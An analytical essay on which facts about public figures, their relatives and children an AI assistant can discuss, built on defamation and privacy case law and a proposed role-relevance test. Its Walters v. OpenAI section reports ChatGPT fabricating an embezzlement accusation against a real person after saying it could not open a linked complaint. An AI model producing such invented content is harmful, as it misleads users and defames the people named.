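A two-way split would class every named person as either public or private. Its main advantage is predictability, which is also why the U.S. Supreme Court preferred broad rules to case-by-case weighing. But it fails for the head teacher, as it does for the school board member. An assistant could discuss the head teacher's divorce if she counted as public, but couldn't discuss her record on bullying if she counted as private.

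A tiered scale would put her somewhere between the user's neighbour and a head of government, which reflects that fame and power come in degrees. But her tier would only indicate how much of her life is open to discussion, and the assistant also needs to know which parts. If a flattering newspaper profile moved her up a tier, more of every part of her life would become open, including her divorce, even though the profile gave nobody a new reason to ask about it. A single scale also combines fame with power, although power gives people more reason than fame does to examine someone's conduct.

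On a subject-relative view, people are public only on particular matters. The head teacher is public when the topic is bullying at her school, but not when it is her marriage. The closest legal category is the limited-purpose public figure. According to a court staff summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Planet Aid v. Reveal* (2022), such people must prove actual malice only for speech that touches on the issues in which they have taken a prominent role.

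The subject-relative view requires a person to have a public role in an important matter, while the approach that the Supreme Court rejected in Gertz required only that the matter be important. Burglary is a matter of public concern, but a burglary victim doesn't become a public figure because her town is debating it. Justice Harry Blackmun, who joined the majority partly because the Court needed one, admitted he sensed "some illogic" in dropping the topic-based rule. His unease is understandable, since a topic is no less important when the people involved are private, but a victim's name usually adds little to a debate about burglary.

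The subject-relative view works poorly for heads of government, because their health, debts and friendships can all affect how they govern. Users can also stretch the subject. Someone who wants to discuss the head teacher's divorce can ask whether a person with such a messy private life is fit to run a school. The view also brings back the unpredictability that the Court wanted to avoid, since two assistants may draw the boundary of the same subject differently.

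Classifying people by the subject under discussion is still the best of the three approaches for an assistant. An assistant can usually tell what a question is about, but it often has to guess how famous the person is. A short list of offices whose holders are public on nearly every subject would cover heads of government. No list can settle how broadly to define a subject, and a Georgia judge had to decide that in one of the first US rulings on defamation by a chatbot.

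### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host who calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". He sued OpenAI over an answer that ChatGPT gave in May 2023 to Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, describes how the answer came about. Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, and it replied that it couldn't open the link. After several more tries, it produced a summary anyway.

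ChatGPT's invented version of the lawsuit concerned embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it identified as Walters. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes the statement that he was "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from the Second Amendment Foundation". Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of fraud or embezzlement.

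Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, she found that Walters was a public figure because he was well known for talking about constitutional rights on the radio and had a large audience. Walters had said his programme attracted 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge considered him at least a limited-purpose public figure on gun rights, because he had voluntarily joined the public discussion and could use his programme to counter false statements.

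Of the two reasons from Gertz, Walters's ability to answer back is the less convincing here. Only Riehl had received the false answer, so if Walters had denied it on air, he would have told more than a million people about the accusation.

The radio trade publication Talkers objected that the court had used Walters's visibility against him on subjects he had never discussed, nonprofits and financial misconduct. The objection has some force, because arguing about gun laws on the radio doesn't obviously invite scrutiny of one's honesty with money. But the supposed victim was a gun rights organisation, and Eric Goldman's blog notes that Walters was one of its media spokesmen. Whether the statement concerned his public role depends on whether that role was arguing about guns or representing the foundation, and both descriptions are about equally natural. An assistant would face the same choice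 if a user asked about Walters's personal finances.

His status did not decide the case. The judge gave three independent grounds for ruling against him:

- **Meaning:** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the claim was false.
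- **Fault:** Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was even negligent, so he could not prove actual malice either. He argued that releasing a product known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, but the judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable however careful it was.
- **Damages:** Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He also could not claim punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

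A private individual with the same evidence would also have lost. The public-figure finding gave the court a second reason to rule for OpenAI on the question of fault, which would have mattered only if OpenAI had been negligent.

Whether a person is public or private could matter more in later cases. By June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) had counted nine defamation claims over AI output in US courts. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, argues that as people trust AI more, judges will find it harder to assume that users disbelieve its false answers. She expects the real test to be cases in which someone relied on a false answer or repeated it widely. A neighbour who lost a job because an employer believed an invented conviction might win by proving that the developer was careless. A radio host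 who lost a contract over a false claim about his public role would still have to prove actual malice, which is very hard when no one at the company knew the sentence existed.

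## Which facts about a public person are open to discussion

Mark Walters was a public figure on gun rights, but it was much less clear whether that opened his finances to discussion. The role-relevance test settles such questions by asking whether a fact bears on how a person performs, or is fit for, their public role. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states the test in the documents discussed above, so the case for using it in an assistant rests on argument and on legal analogies. The earlier argument for discussing true facts has three premises:

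1. A public role gives other people a claim to judge how its holder performs it.
2. They cannot judge this without certain facts.
3. The claim extends to those facts and no further.

### Whether the argument holds

A claim to judge someone is easiest to defend when that person has power over others. A legislator votes on other people's taxes, a judge can send them to prison, and a chief executive can close the largest employer in a town. An actor has no such power over her audience, but she may have power over a film crew, and if she bullies them, future colleagues have good reason to ask about it. Her fans' curiosity about her marriage doesn't give them a claim to know about it, however many fans she has.

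The need for facts is harder to define, because almost any fact is evidence of something. A legislator's poor sleep, for example, may affect how she votes. If that were enough, the test would exclude nothing, so it needs a threshold. A reasonable one is that the fact could change a fair-minded person's view of how she does the job, and that no less private fact would do as well. If she missed a third of this year's votes, constituents can see from her attendance record how often she failed to represent them. Her medical file might explain the absences, but constituents can judge most of what matters without it.

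Most of the disagreement is about the limit. A person's public role doesn't justify discussing facts unconnected with it, but there may be other reasons to discuss them. For example, the public has an interest in how the state treats offenders, whoever they are. Driving has nothing to do with being a prince, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed an article about a speeding fine that Prince Ernst August von Hannover received on a French motorway, because an offence is a proper subject of public discussion.

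Applying the limit to harmless facts would also be absurd. If a judge tells a local newspaper that he keeps bees, an assistant can mention it even though it isn't relevant to his rulings. The limit is needed only for facts that a reasonable person might want to keep from strangers.

### Princess Caroline's photographs

European judges have considered a similar argument in cases about the press. In 2004, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on photographs of Princess Caroline von Hannover, the eldest daughter of Monaco's then reigning prince. German magazines had shown her shopping, cycling, playing tennis and tripping over at a beach club. The German courts classed her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", so outside her home she was protected only in a "secluded place" where she had withdrawn to be alone. She objected that she would need a permanent record of her movements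 to prove, months later, where each picture was taken.

The judges unanimously found that Germany had not protected her private life. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Court of Human Rights* says that classifying her as such a figure could not by itself justify the intrusion. The International Federation of Journalists' *The European Court of Justice decides on right of privacy*, whose title names the wrong court, reports that the decision depended on her having no official function. On that reasoning, her fame mattered little because she performed no official duties for readers to judge.

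In *Von Hannover v Germany* (2012), Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a photograph of them in a street in St. Moritz during a skiing holiday. It accompanied articles about the illness of her father, Prince Rainier, and how his family was behaving during it. The German courts had banned two similar pictures that served only as entertainment, but they allowed this one because the reigning prince's illness was a matter of general interest. The European court found that view reasonable and ruled unanimously against the couple. It also considered Caroline a public figure. A judge who agreed with the result in her earlier case had already taken that view, because she had played a part in European public life for years.

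The couple had argued that the prince's illness could justify any picture of them, because the press could treat either a visit to him or their absence as news. The European Court of Human Rights did not rule on pictures that might be published later, but noted that Germany's constitutional court gave no weight to an article that was merely a pretext for printing a photograph.

This worry applies even more to an assistant, because a user can invent a pretext in one sentence. Someone who wants to know where the princess is skiing can ask whether she is neglecting her sick father. An assistant can check whether the public question can still be answered without the private detail. Readers can learn that Monaco's ruler is ill, and who is carrying out his duties, without learning where anyone is skiing. By that standard the photograph added very little, and the 2004 ruling is the better guide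 for an assistant. The 2012 ruling also rests partly on the freedom that national courts have in weighing such interests, which an assistant's developer has no reason to claim.

### An actor's arrest

On the same day in 2012, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Axel Springer v. Germany*, which concerned articles in the newspaper *Bild* about a television actor's arrest and conviction for possessing cocaine. German courts had banned the articles. The judges listed six things to weigh:

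- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person has dealt with the media in the past
- how the publisher obtained the information, and whether it is true
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- how severe the penalty on the publisher is

The actor had starred as a police superintendent in 54 episodes of a popular series. The judges thought this increased the public's interest in his arrest, since his character enforced the law. This is one of the weaker parts of the ruling, because an actor's job is to play a role, and his drug use was no evidence that he played it badly. The judges had better reasons too, which were that police had arrested him in public, in a tent at the Munich beer festival, that a prosecutor had confirmed the facts, that criminal proceedings are of some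 general interest anyway, and that he had talked about his private life in interviews.

The ban therefore violated *Bild*'s freedom of expression, although the offence was fairly minor and newspapers would probably have ignored it if he had been unknown. Five judges at the European Court of Human Rights dissented. Careful judges can reach opposite results when they are given a list of considerations but not told how much weight each one has.

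The same judgment cites earlier cases in which a famous singer's money troubles and rumours about a president's marriage did not count as matters of general interest. These examples are more useful to an assistant than the list because they show that even a head of state or a celebrity can keep some things private.

### The American tort

US law can treat publicizing true but private facts about someone as a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977), an influential summary of the law, a person is liable for publicizing a matter of someone's private life if it would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person" and is not "of legitimate concern to the public".

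First Amendment Watch's *Privacy (Embarrassing Private Facts)* explains that truth is no defence to a claim over the publication of private facts, because the complaint is that the revelation is true but too intimate. The Digital Media Law Project's *Publication of Private Facts* gives HIV status, sexual orientation and financial troubles as examples, and adds that newsworthy facts are exempt. This exemption for matters of legitimate public concern resembles the role-relevance test but is broader, since a matter can concern the public without bearing on anyone's role.

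The tort's constitutional position is weak. According to the Restatement's note, reproduced in SeltzerWiki's *Privacy Torts*, nobody had established with certainty that liability for true statements was compatible with the First Amendment. In Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court had already ruled out liability for publicising facts in public records.

The tort's "publicity" requirement is a larger problem in applying it to assistants. Under the Restatement, telling one person or a small group doesn't count. The fact has to reach the public at large, or enough people that it is substantially certain to become public knowledge. The North Carolina Press Association's *What legal rules govern private facts cases* quotes the Oregon Supreme Court's complaint that the tort punishes the press but not "gossip-mongers in neighborhood taverns". An assistant's answer to one user looks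 more like gossip than like a newspaper report. But if ten thousand users each ask about a judge's HIV status, the fact may become public knowledge even though no single answer publicised it. It is unclear whether a court would add the answers together.

A small audience can also be the one that matters most. SeltzerWiki includes the case of Joy Miller, who sued Motorola for telling her co-workers about her mastectomy. An Illinois appeal court rejected the company's argument that a disclosure must always be widespread and in writing. Miller had taken early retirement, and she presumably cared more about her colleagues knowing than about strangers in another state knowing. An assistant could do the same damage by answering one colleague's question, so it should ask, as the law does, whether a fact is of legitimate public concern, regardless of how many people would learn it.

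### Four people and seven kinds of fact

The table applies the role-relevance test to four invented people: a national legislator, the chief executive of a publicly traded company, a film actor and an appeal court judge. "Open" means an assistant can discuss the fact if it has a good source. "Closed" means it should treat the fact as it would if the person were a private individual.

| Fact | Legislator | Chief executive | Actor | Judge |
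|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and decisions | Open | Open for decisions about the company | Open for choice of work | Open for rulings |
| Finances | Open where they could create a conflict of interest | Open for pay and dealings in the company's shares | Mostly closed | Open where they overlap with a case |
| Health | Open only as far as it affects capacity to serve | Open only as far as it affects running the company | Closed | Open only as far as it affects capacity to judge |
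| Sexuality | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Religion | Closed unless she relies on it in office | Closed unless he imposes it on staff | Closed | Closed unless she relies on it in a ruling |
| Home address | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| An affair | Open if with a lobbyist or an employee | Open if with an employee | Closed | Open if with a lawyer or party in a case |

"Votes" means votes cast in the role, not in a secret ballot. A fact marked closed in the table becomes open to discussion if the person talks about it publicly, which is how most users come to know an actor's religion or sexuality.

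The row about affairs shows that the same conduct can be open or closed to discussion depending on who else is involved. A judge's affair with a neighbour doesn't make her worse at her job, but an affair with a lawyer who is arguing before her deprives the other side of a fair hearing. An assistant can report the affair with the lawyer without describing how the two met. In the first case, the neighbour has done nothing to warrant a mention.

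### Illness and other hard cells

A legislator's illness is a difficult case because it can destroy her ability to serve but is also one of the most private facts about her. It helps to separate three questions that people often ask together: whether she is doing the work, whether she will be able to continue, and what is medically wrong with her.

An assistant can almost always discuss whether a legislator who is ill is doing her job. It can report how many votes she missed, that aides answered questions addressed to her, and what her office said about it. Her ability to continue matters most when she seeks another term. If she is running for a six-year term and has an illness that will probably kill her within a year, voters would reasonably want to know, so her prognosis is relevant. The name of the disease usually adds little.

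A legislator's treated depression is not open to discussion if it has never kept her from a vote, even though some voters would count it against her. If every past diagnosis were open, politicians would have a reason to avoid treatment, and voters would have less healthy representatives. Whether a condition is open to discussion also depends on how much power the person exercises alone. Colleagues can outvote a confused legislator, but a head of government may have to decide alone whether to use force.

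Focusing on a legislator's performance has a real weakness, because aides and relatives may hide an illness so that voters see no decline until it is severe. But finding out is mainly a job for reporters, who can question colleagues and ask for a response, while an assistant has no comparable way to investigate. Once a reliable outlet has published evidence that the legislator can't do the job, an assistant can pass it on and name the outlet.

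A home address is harder to classify when an office has a residence requirement. If a rival claims that a legislator lives outside her district, her place of residence affects whether she may hold the seat. A user needs to know whether election officials or a court have ruled on the claim, and perhaps which town she lives in. A street address would let people check the claim in person, but also wait for her outside her home.

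People can easily infer too much from a public figure's religion. A user who asks whether an appeal judge's faith will decide an abortion case raises a fair question about bias, but her past rulings are better evidence, because people who share a religion disagree about abortion and about what a judge should do with personal beliefs. If she has given a speech on how her faith guides her work, the speech is open to discussion and an assistant should quote it fairly.

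The test also applies to the school board member's bankruptcy. She votes on the district's budget, so a recent bankruptcy has some bearing on her role, and an assistant that finds the court record can confirm it to a parent who asks. The bankruptcy is weak evidence of recklessness, since medical bills can also cause one, so the answer should give the date and any known cause. If the parent only asks who she is, the assistant has little reason to mention it.

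### Hypocrisy and character

One objection is that private conduct can expose a public lie. Suppose the legislator campaigns for prison sentences for drug users and takes cocaine at weekends. The test may already allow discussion of her drug use, because voters judge a politician's sincerity as well as her votes, and she is asking the state to punish others for what she does herself. *Bild*'s publisher made a broader version of this argument to the European Court of Human Rights about the television actor, who had claimed to have given up drugs after an earlier conviction. The publisher argued that when prominent people use the media to create an image, the media should be able to correct it.

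As a general rule, the argument goes too far, because nearly everyone falls short of their image and a right to correct images would open almost every life to scrutiny. Exposing hypocrisy is most justified when the person has used or sought power to hold others to a standard that they break themselves. It also requires proof of the conduct. A legislator who opposes same-sex marriage and is rumoured to be gay may sincerely hold that position even if the rumour is true, and an assistant that repeats the rumour exposes his sexuality whether or not he is a hypocrite. If a reliable outlet has documented the contradiction, the assistant can describe what it reported, but shouldn't try to establish the contradiction itself.

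Voters may also care about character for its own sake. Someone may reasonably think that a president who lies to his wife will lie to the country. Wanting a fact doesn't create a right to it. Many people think, for example, that employers should not ask applicants whether they plan to have children, even if they want to know. But voters, unlike employers, don't have to give reasons for their choice, and nobody can tell them that character is irrelevant to it.

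The objection is most convincing for powerful offices and new candidates. A president has to handle emergencies that no manifesto covers, so the role requires judgement and honesty. A first-time candidate has no voting record, so voters have little to go on besides character. The test can accommodate both by treating character as part of fitness for office, but the evidence should still come first from how the candidate treated people they had power over or duties to, such as employees, clients, creditors and investors. Marital rumours are poor evidence by comparison, and in the earlier European cases they were not of general interest even when they concerned a president. A drawback of the test is that some voters will lack a fact they would have used.

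### Selling privacy and hiding behind it

Some celebrities earn money from their private lives, which makes their complaints about exposure look selective. An actor may sell her wedding photographs to one magazine and then object when another reports her divorce. The publisher of *Bild* claimed that an actor it had reported on had waived his right to privacy through his interviews. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the interviews reduced the protection he could expect, but noted that past cooperation with the press does not remove all protection.

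Selling one part of a life is a poor reason to treat the rest as open to discussion. An assistant can describe the actor's wedding dress because she published the wedding, but that doesn't make her medical history open too. A sale matters more when the product depends on a private fact being true. An actor who charges for a course on lasting marriage has made her own marriage relevant to people deciding whether to buy it, much as the fitness influencer's qualifications are relevant to people who buy her diet plan.

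A more serious worry is that powerful people could use the test to avoid scrutiny. A chief executive could describe sexual harassment as an affair, or a large political donor could claim to have no public role. The wording of the test leaves some room for this because someone has to decide what the role is, and powerful people have lawyers and press officers to argue for a narrow description.

A person's role is best defined by the power they have, whatever their title. A donor who chooses which candidates can afford to run has a political role, so his donations are open to discussion even if he has never given an interview. A chief executive's relationship with an employee is open to discussion because he has power over her job, even if he calls it private. Serious allegations of wrongdoing in a role are also open if they are properly sourced, even if the person denies them.

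Reports of abuse often begin as rumours that no newspaper will print, so an assistant that waits for a reliable source will say nothing about them during that time. But an assistant that repeated rumours would also repeat false ones about innocent people, because it couldn't interview anyone to find out which were true. For most powerful people, waiting for a reliable source withholds little that the assistant could have proved.

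### Disclosed and leaked facts

A fact that a person chose to publish differs from one that became public without their choosing, even if both are now easy to find online. The California Supreme Court came close to rejecting this distinction in Gill v. Hearst (1953), another case in SeltzerWiki. A magazine had printed a photograph of a couple embracing at their ice cream stand in a Los Angeles market. The court held that the photograph alone did not violate their privacy, because they had let everyone in the market see them. Justice Jesse Carter dissented, arguing that behaviour in front of a tiny part of the public was not consent to observation by millions of readers.

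Carter's position is closer to Nissenbaum's, since the recipients had changed, and it also fits assistants better. A chief executive who describes his alcoholism in a memoir has made it public, and an assistant can discuss the book. If he described it at a support meeting and someone posted a recording, he told only a dozen people, who had promised to keep it to themselves. Posting the recording online doesn't make the two disclosures equivalent.

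A fact that is relevant to someone's public role is still relevant if it was leaked. Leaked financial records showing that a legislator took money from a company she regulates are as relevant to her job as published ones would be. But an assistant also has to consider whether the material is genuine and whether it includes other people's information. It can report what established outlets have verified about the payments and leave out the rest, such as bank details and her children's names, because the public doesn't need it to judge her work.

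Even an officially confirmed fact may not be open to discussion. In the *Axel Springer* case, the German courts held that the publisher could rely on the story's truth because the prosecutor had confirmed it, but still had to weigh the actor's privacy. Similarly, an assistant that has a reliable citation for a claim often still has to weigh the person's privacy.

### Allegations and inferences

When an assistant reports an existing allegation, it can say who made it, what evidence they gave, whether the accused person denied it and whether a court has ruled. For example, it can write, "A former aide told a newspaper that the legislator took bribes, which she denies." A user can check whether the aide said this. But attribution is not a complete defence. In *Axel Springer*, the European Court of Human Rights said that whether the press can be excused from its usual duty to verify damaging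 claims about private individuals depends on how serious the claim is and how reliable the source reasonably seems. Adding "according to a post" doesn't make an anonymous accusation that a judge committed rape fit to repeat.

When an assistant infers a trait, it creates a claim that may not have existed before. Users may ask it whether an actor is gay, judging from his voice, or whether a legislator has dementia, judging from a video of her pausing mid-sentence. The inference discloses something private if it is right and, if it is wrong, spreads a falsehood with no witness or document that the person could challenge.

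Such inferences are also likely to be wrong, even with a good method. Suppose that 1 in 100 legislators has a certain neurological disease, and that an assistant correctly classifies 90 percent of those who have it and 90 percent of those who don't. Among 1,000 legislators, it would flag 9 of the 10 who have the disease and 99 of the 990 who don't. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged, about 8 percent, would have the disease. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises for any uncommon trait.

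A diagnosis's relevance to a public role rarely justifies inferring it, because voters can learn what they need from observable conduct. If the legislator lost her place four times in a debate, an assistant can tell the user that, and the user can watch the recording. Adding "dementia" makes a guess look like a medical finding. The same applies when a user supplies the material. Stating a diagnosis that appears nowhere in a set of uploaded speeches would probably go beyond the summarising and classifying that OpenAI allows, though OpenAI gives no example of this kind.

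### Answering part of a question

Many questions about public people mix facts that are open to discussion with facts that are not. Answering only the open part is better than answering everything or refusing. In OpenAI's example, the model gives the Toronto mayor's office phone number but withholds her personal one. The same approach works for health or relationships, though this extends OpenAI's example and is not a published rule.

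Suppose a user asks, "Why has my senator missed so many votes? Does she have dementia?" In a good answer, the assistant gives the number of missed votes, compares it with her colleagues' attendance, and reports her office's explanation. If a reliable newspaper has interviewed colleagues about her capacity, the assistant also reports what they said and how she responded. It then says it won't guess at a diagnosis from her behaviour. The user gets nearly everything that bears on the senator's work, and can ask her office about the rest.

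How the assistant declines also matters. If it says that one actor is straight but that it can't discuss another's sexuality, users will conclude that the second is not. It should decline to speculate about sexuality in the same words whatever it has found, and discuss the subject when the person has done so publicly. Similarly, "I can't repeat the rumours about his health" is a bad refusal because it reveals that there are rumours.

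When local law requires an omission, OpenAI instructs its model to tell the user what type of information it has left out and why, without revealing the content. This approach is sensible for privacy too, as long as the type is general. Saying "I've left out medical details" is usually safe when the question is about health, but when the question is about a judge's rulings, it would suggest that there was something to hide, so the assistant should just discuss the rulings.

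Asking users why they want a fact that is normally off limits seldom helps an assistant decide whether to discuss it, since anyone can claim to be a worried constituent. But the answer can help the assistant find a better way to meet the user's need. A user who wants a judge's home address to complain about a ruling needs to know how to appeal or which body handles complaints about judges, and neither requires the address.

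## Relatives, children and associates of public figures

The role-relevance test opens some facts about a legislator to discussion because she has power over the people who want to know them. Her brother holds no office and has no such power, and knowing everything about him wouldn't help constituents judge her votes. An assistant should therefore start by treating him, like her husband, children and friends, as a private individual. OpenAI and Anthropic don't address relatives in the documents discussed above, so this default rests on argument and on rules made for courts and the press.

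A spouse is a slightly harder case than a brother, because someone who marries a senator knows that reporters will take an interest. But expecting attention doesn't give the spouse a public role, such as voting on legislation.

### A divorce in Palm Beach

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) concerned Mary Alice Firestone, a former schoolteacher who had married an heir to a tyre fortune. After they separated, she sued for maintenance and he countersued for divorce, alleging extreme cruelty and adultery. After an intermittent 17-month trial, the judge granted the divorce but called much of the testimony unreliable and made no finding of adultery. *Time* magazine reported that her husband had won the divorce on grounds of cruelty and adultery. A Florida jury awarded her $100,000 in damages.

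*Time* argued that she was a public figure and so had to prove actual malice. The Court disagreed because she had no prominent role in society, "other than perhaps Palm Beach society", and curiosity about a rich couple's marriage did not make it a public controversy. Going to court was hardly her choice, since only the state can dissolve a marriage. She may have given a few press conferences to satisfy reporters, but the Court saw no attempt to influence the case or any wider dispute. It still set aside the award because no Florida court had properly decided whether *Time* was at fault.

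Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, noting that Firestone belonged to a social set that the press followed, that she subscribed to a press-clipping service, and that local newspapers had printed at least 88 articles about the case. He also objected that the majority was judging which public interests were legitimate, a task the Court had tried to spare judges in Gertz.

Marshall was probably right that she could respond publicly, but that is the weaker of the two reasons for treating someone as public. Her marriage had brought her money and attention but no authority over other people. His other objection matters less for an assistant, because applying the role-relevance test always requires it to decide which interests are legitimate.

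An assistant could easily repeat *Time*'s mistake of reporting the husband's allegation as the divorce court's finding. The Supreme Court held that an unclear ruling did not entitle the magazine to choose the most damaging of several readings. Divorce files often contain accusations by angry relatives, so an assistant summarising one needs to distinguish what each side alleged from what the judge decided.

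### How a relative becomes public

Relatives become public when they do something that gives outsiders good reason to judge them, and only on that matter. Suppose the legislator's husband tours the country promoting her plan to close small hospitals. People can ask whether his figures are right and whether he owns shares in a hospital company, but his medical history remains private. If she makes him an unpaid adviser and officials start taking his calls, he has a role in government whatever his title. Standing beside her on election night doesn't make him public in this way, because he hasn't asked anyone to believe or do anything.

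Relatives who trade on the family name also open some of their lives to discussion. If the legislator's sister sells introductions to politicians, her clients are paying for the connection, so her fees and client list are fair subjects. A sister who runs a bakery under the same surname isn't trading on the name just because voters recognise it. An assistant would need some evidence, such as an advertisement or a client's account, before suggesting that she was.

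Some relatives become relevant without seeking attention. If a politician's husband buys shares in a company the day before she votes to subsidise it, voters need to know about the purchase to judge her vote. There may be an innocent explanation, so an assistant should give the dates and whatever the couple have said about the timing. The same exception covers bribes paid to an official's son or brother, because such payments are part of the official's own conduct. Without it, protecting relatives could let officials hide bribes, which is the most serious objection to that protection.

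British newspapers follow a similar rule when they report crime. Under the Editors' Code of Practice, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO, 2026) enforces for its members, editors should not generally identify the relatives or friends of an accused or convicted person without their consent, unless they are "genuinely relevant to the story". If a man is charged with fraud, his brother isn't relevant just because they are related, but the brother may well be if he kept the accounts of the company involved.

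Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living people is somewhat more permissive about names. Editors may name a subject's close relatives if a reliable source supports the name and it helps readers understand the subject. They are supposed to presume in favour of privacy for relatives who aren't well known themselves, and to remove names that lack proper sources. This works for an encyclopedia partly because the article stays about its subject. But a user can ask an assistant about a public figure's wife alone, and a good reason to name her in her husband's biography doesn't justify building a profile of her.

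### Children of famous parents

Young children have the strongest claim to the default, since they can't choose whether to enter public life. The claimant in the Court of Appeal's *Murray v Big Pictures (UK) Limited* (2008) was the son of the Harry Potter author J.K. Rowling. When he was 19 months old, a photographer with a long lens took his picture in an Edinburgh street as his father pushed him to a café, and the *Sunday Express* magazine printed it. Express Newspapers settled, leaving the picture agency as the only defendant. The first judge threw out the claim because he thought that an ordinary walk down a street carried no expectation of privacy, and that the parents were really seeking privacy for themselves.

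The Court of Appeal restored the claim, holding that the boy had his own right to privacy, distinct from his parents', and might reasonably expect privacy where his famous mother could not. The judges drew on a test from the Press Complaints Commission, a British press watchdog, of whether a newspaper would write the same story about an ordinary person. Their ruling was tentative because they had to decide only whether the claim deserved a trial. They found it "at least arguable" that the boy would win on this point.

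The Court of Appeal ruled more firmly in *Weller v Associated Newspapers Ltd* (2015). Mail Online had published seven photographs of the musician Paul Weller shopping and visiting a café in Los Angeles with his 16-year-old daughter and 10-month-old twins. The photographer had assured Weller that publishers would blur the children's faces, but Mail Online didn't know this and left them clear. The trial judge awarded the daughter £5,000 and each twin £2,500, and the publisher lost its appeal. The appeal judges considered it critical that the claimants were children and that the website had identified them by surname. They held that a parent's fame cannot by itself reduce a child's privacy, and that it may create a "special vulnerability" because of the risk to the child's safety.

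Parents can weaken this protection by courting publicity for a child, for example by taking a toddler onto the red carpet at a premiere. Merely talking about the family in interviews, as Weller had, doesn't remove it. The judges took into account that his daughter had once modelled for *Teen Vogue*, but she still won.

Both cases concern photographs and English law, and publishing the Weller pictures would have been lawful in California. The rulings therefore apply to an assistant's written answers only by analogy, but the reasoning about safety applies at least as well to text. While a photograph shows where a child was when it was taken, a stranger who knows the name of the child's school can find the child there on any school day.

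The judges in *Weller* didn't let children block all news about their parents. They discussed an earlier case in which the court had stopped a newspaper from revealing an entertainer's affair, partly because his teenage children would have faced ridicule at school. The judge in that case added that children's interests don't automatically prevail when there is a real public interest in the story. An assistant can therefore still discuss a legislator's affair with a lobbyist, even though this may make her daughter miserable at school, but it can at least avoid mentioning the daughter.

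The Editors' Code is clearer than the case law. It bars editors from using a parent's fame or position as the "sole justification" for publishing details of a child's private life, and IPSO requires an exceptional public interest before a newspaper can override the interests of a child under 16. In *Weller*, the publisher's barrister complained that the courts' tests were too vague for an editor deciding whether to print a picture, and the presiding judge had some sympathy with the complaint. Hancock, in *Weller case highlights need for guidance on photography, privacy and the press*, also argued for clearer guidance.

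### Questions about a politician's children

An AI assistant can often say whether a senator has children, since many politicians mention their families in official biographies and a simple yes rarely helps anyone find a child. If a senator has never mentioned having children, however, an assistant shouldn't work out the answer from her cousins' social media posts. Press Gazette describes an IPSO ruling on articles about a parent whose three children had been involved in an incident. The articles gave the children's ages but not their names, and the regulator's committee accepted that their involvement was relevant. However, it found that a photograph showing one child's full face breached the Code. The photograph was ten years old, but the child was still under 16.

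An assistant should be more guarded when a user asks for the names of a senator's children and where they go to school. It should not name the school, even if a local newspaper once printed it. A child's name is less dangerous on its own, and if the senator announced her baby's name to the press, the assistant can repeat the announcement without adding anything else about the child. If she campaigns to abolish private schools while paying for one, the assistant can report that her child attends a private school without naming it, because the charge of hypocrisy doesn't depend on which school it is.

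If a user asks whether a senator's son made money from her office, the question is mostly about the senator, so an assistant should answer as fully as good sources allow. If the son is an adult and reliable outlets have named him, the assistant can name him too, and explain who paid him, what the payer wanted from his mother and whether anyone has investigated. A well-paid job in an industry she regulates is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove a favour. The relevance of his income doesn't extend to unrelated parts of his private life, such as his divorce.

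A parent's fame alone never justifies guessing who a child's parents are. The publisher's barrister in *Weller* described a case in which a newspaper printed a child's photograph solely to encourage speculation, based on a supposed resemblance, that the Mayor of London was the father. An assistant that compared a child's face with a public figure's at a user's request would invite the same speculation, and a wrong answer could name a stranger as the child's parent.

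### Staff, donors, former partners and victims

Only some of the people who work for a public figure share in that person's power. A chief of staff who decides which lobbyists see a minister should expect questions about those decisions. A clerk who books the minister's trains shouldn't expect questions about the bookings, unless the minister used them to take private holidays at public expense. Even then, naming the clerk probably adds nothing.

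Large donors can have a political role of their own, but a retired teacher who gave a candidate $250 doesn't acquire one just because her name is in a public register. Such registers let voters see who pays for campaigns, and an assistant can use one to list a senator's biggest backers. If it used the same register to tell a landlord which party a tenant supports, it would take the information out of the setting that justified collecting it, which is the kind of flow Nissenbaum warns about.

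Divorcing a minister doesn't make a man a public figure. If he publishes a memoir of the marriage, people can discuss the book, though it gives only his account, which she may dispute. If he accuses her of violence and a reliable outlet reports the accusation, an assistant can report it with her response. It has no reason to add where he lives or whether he has remarried.

Victims need more protection than other associates, because somebody else's wrongdoing created the association. The Editors' Code bars newspapers from identifying a victim of sexual assault, or publishing material likely to identify one, unless they have adequate justification and are legally free to do so. The rule on material likely to identify a victim is particularly useful for an assistant, because a user could ask it to search for and combine her age from one article, her home town from another and her former employer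 from a third. The assistant should decline unless she has chosen to speak under her own name, in which case it should keep to what she has chosen to discuss.

### People named in released documents

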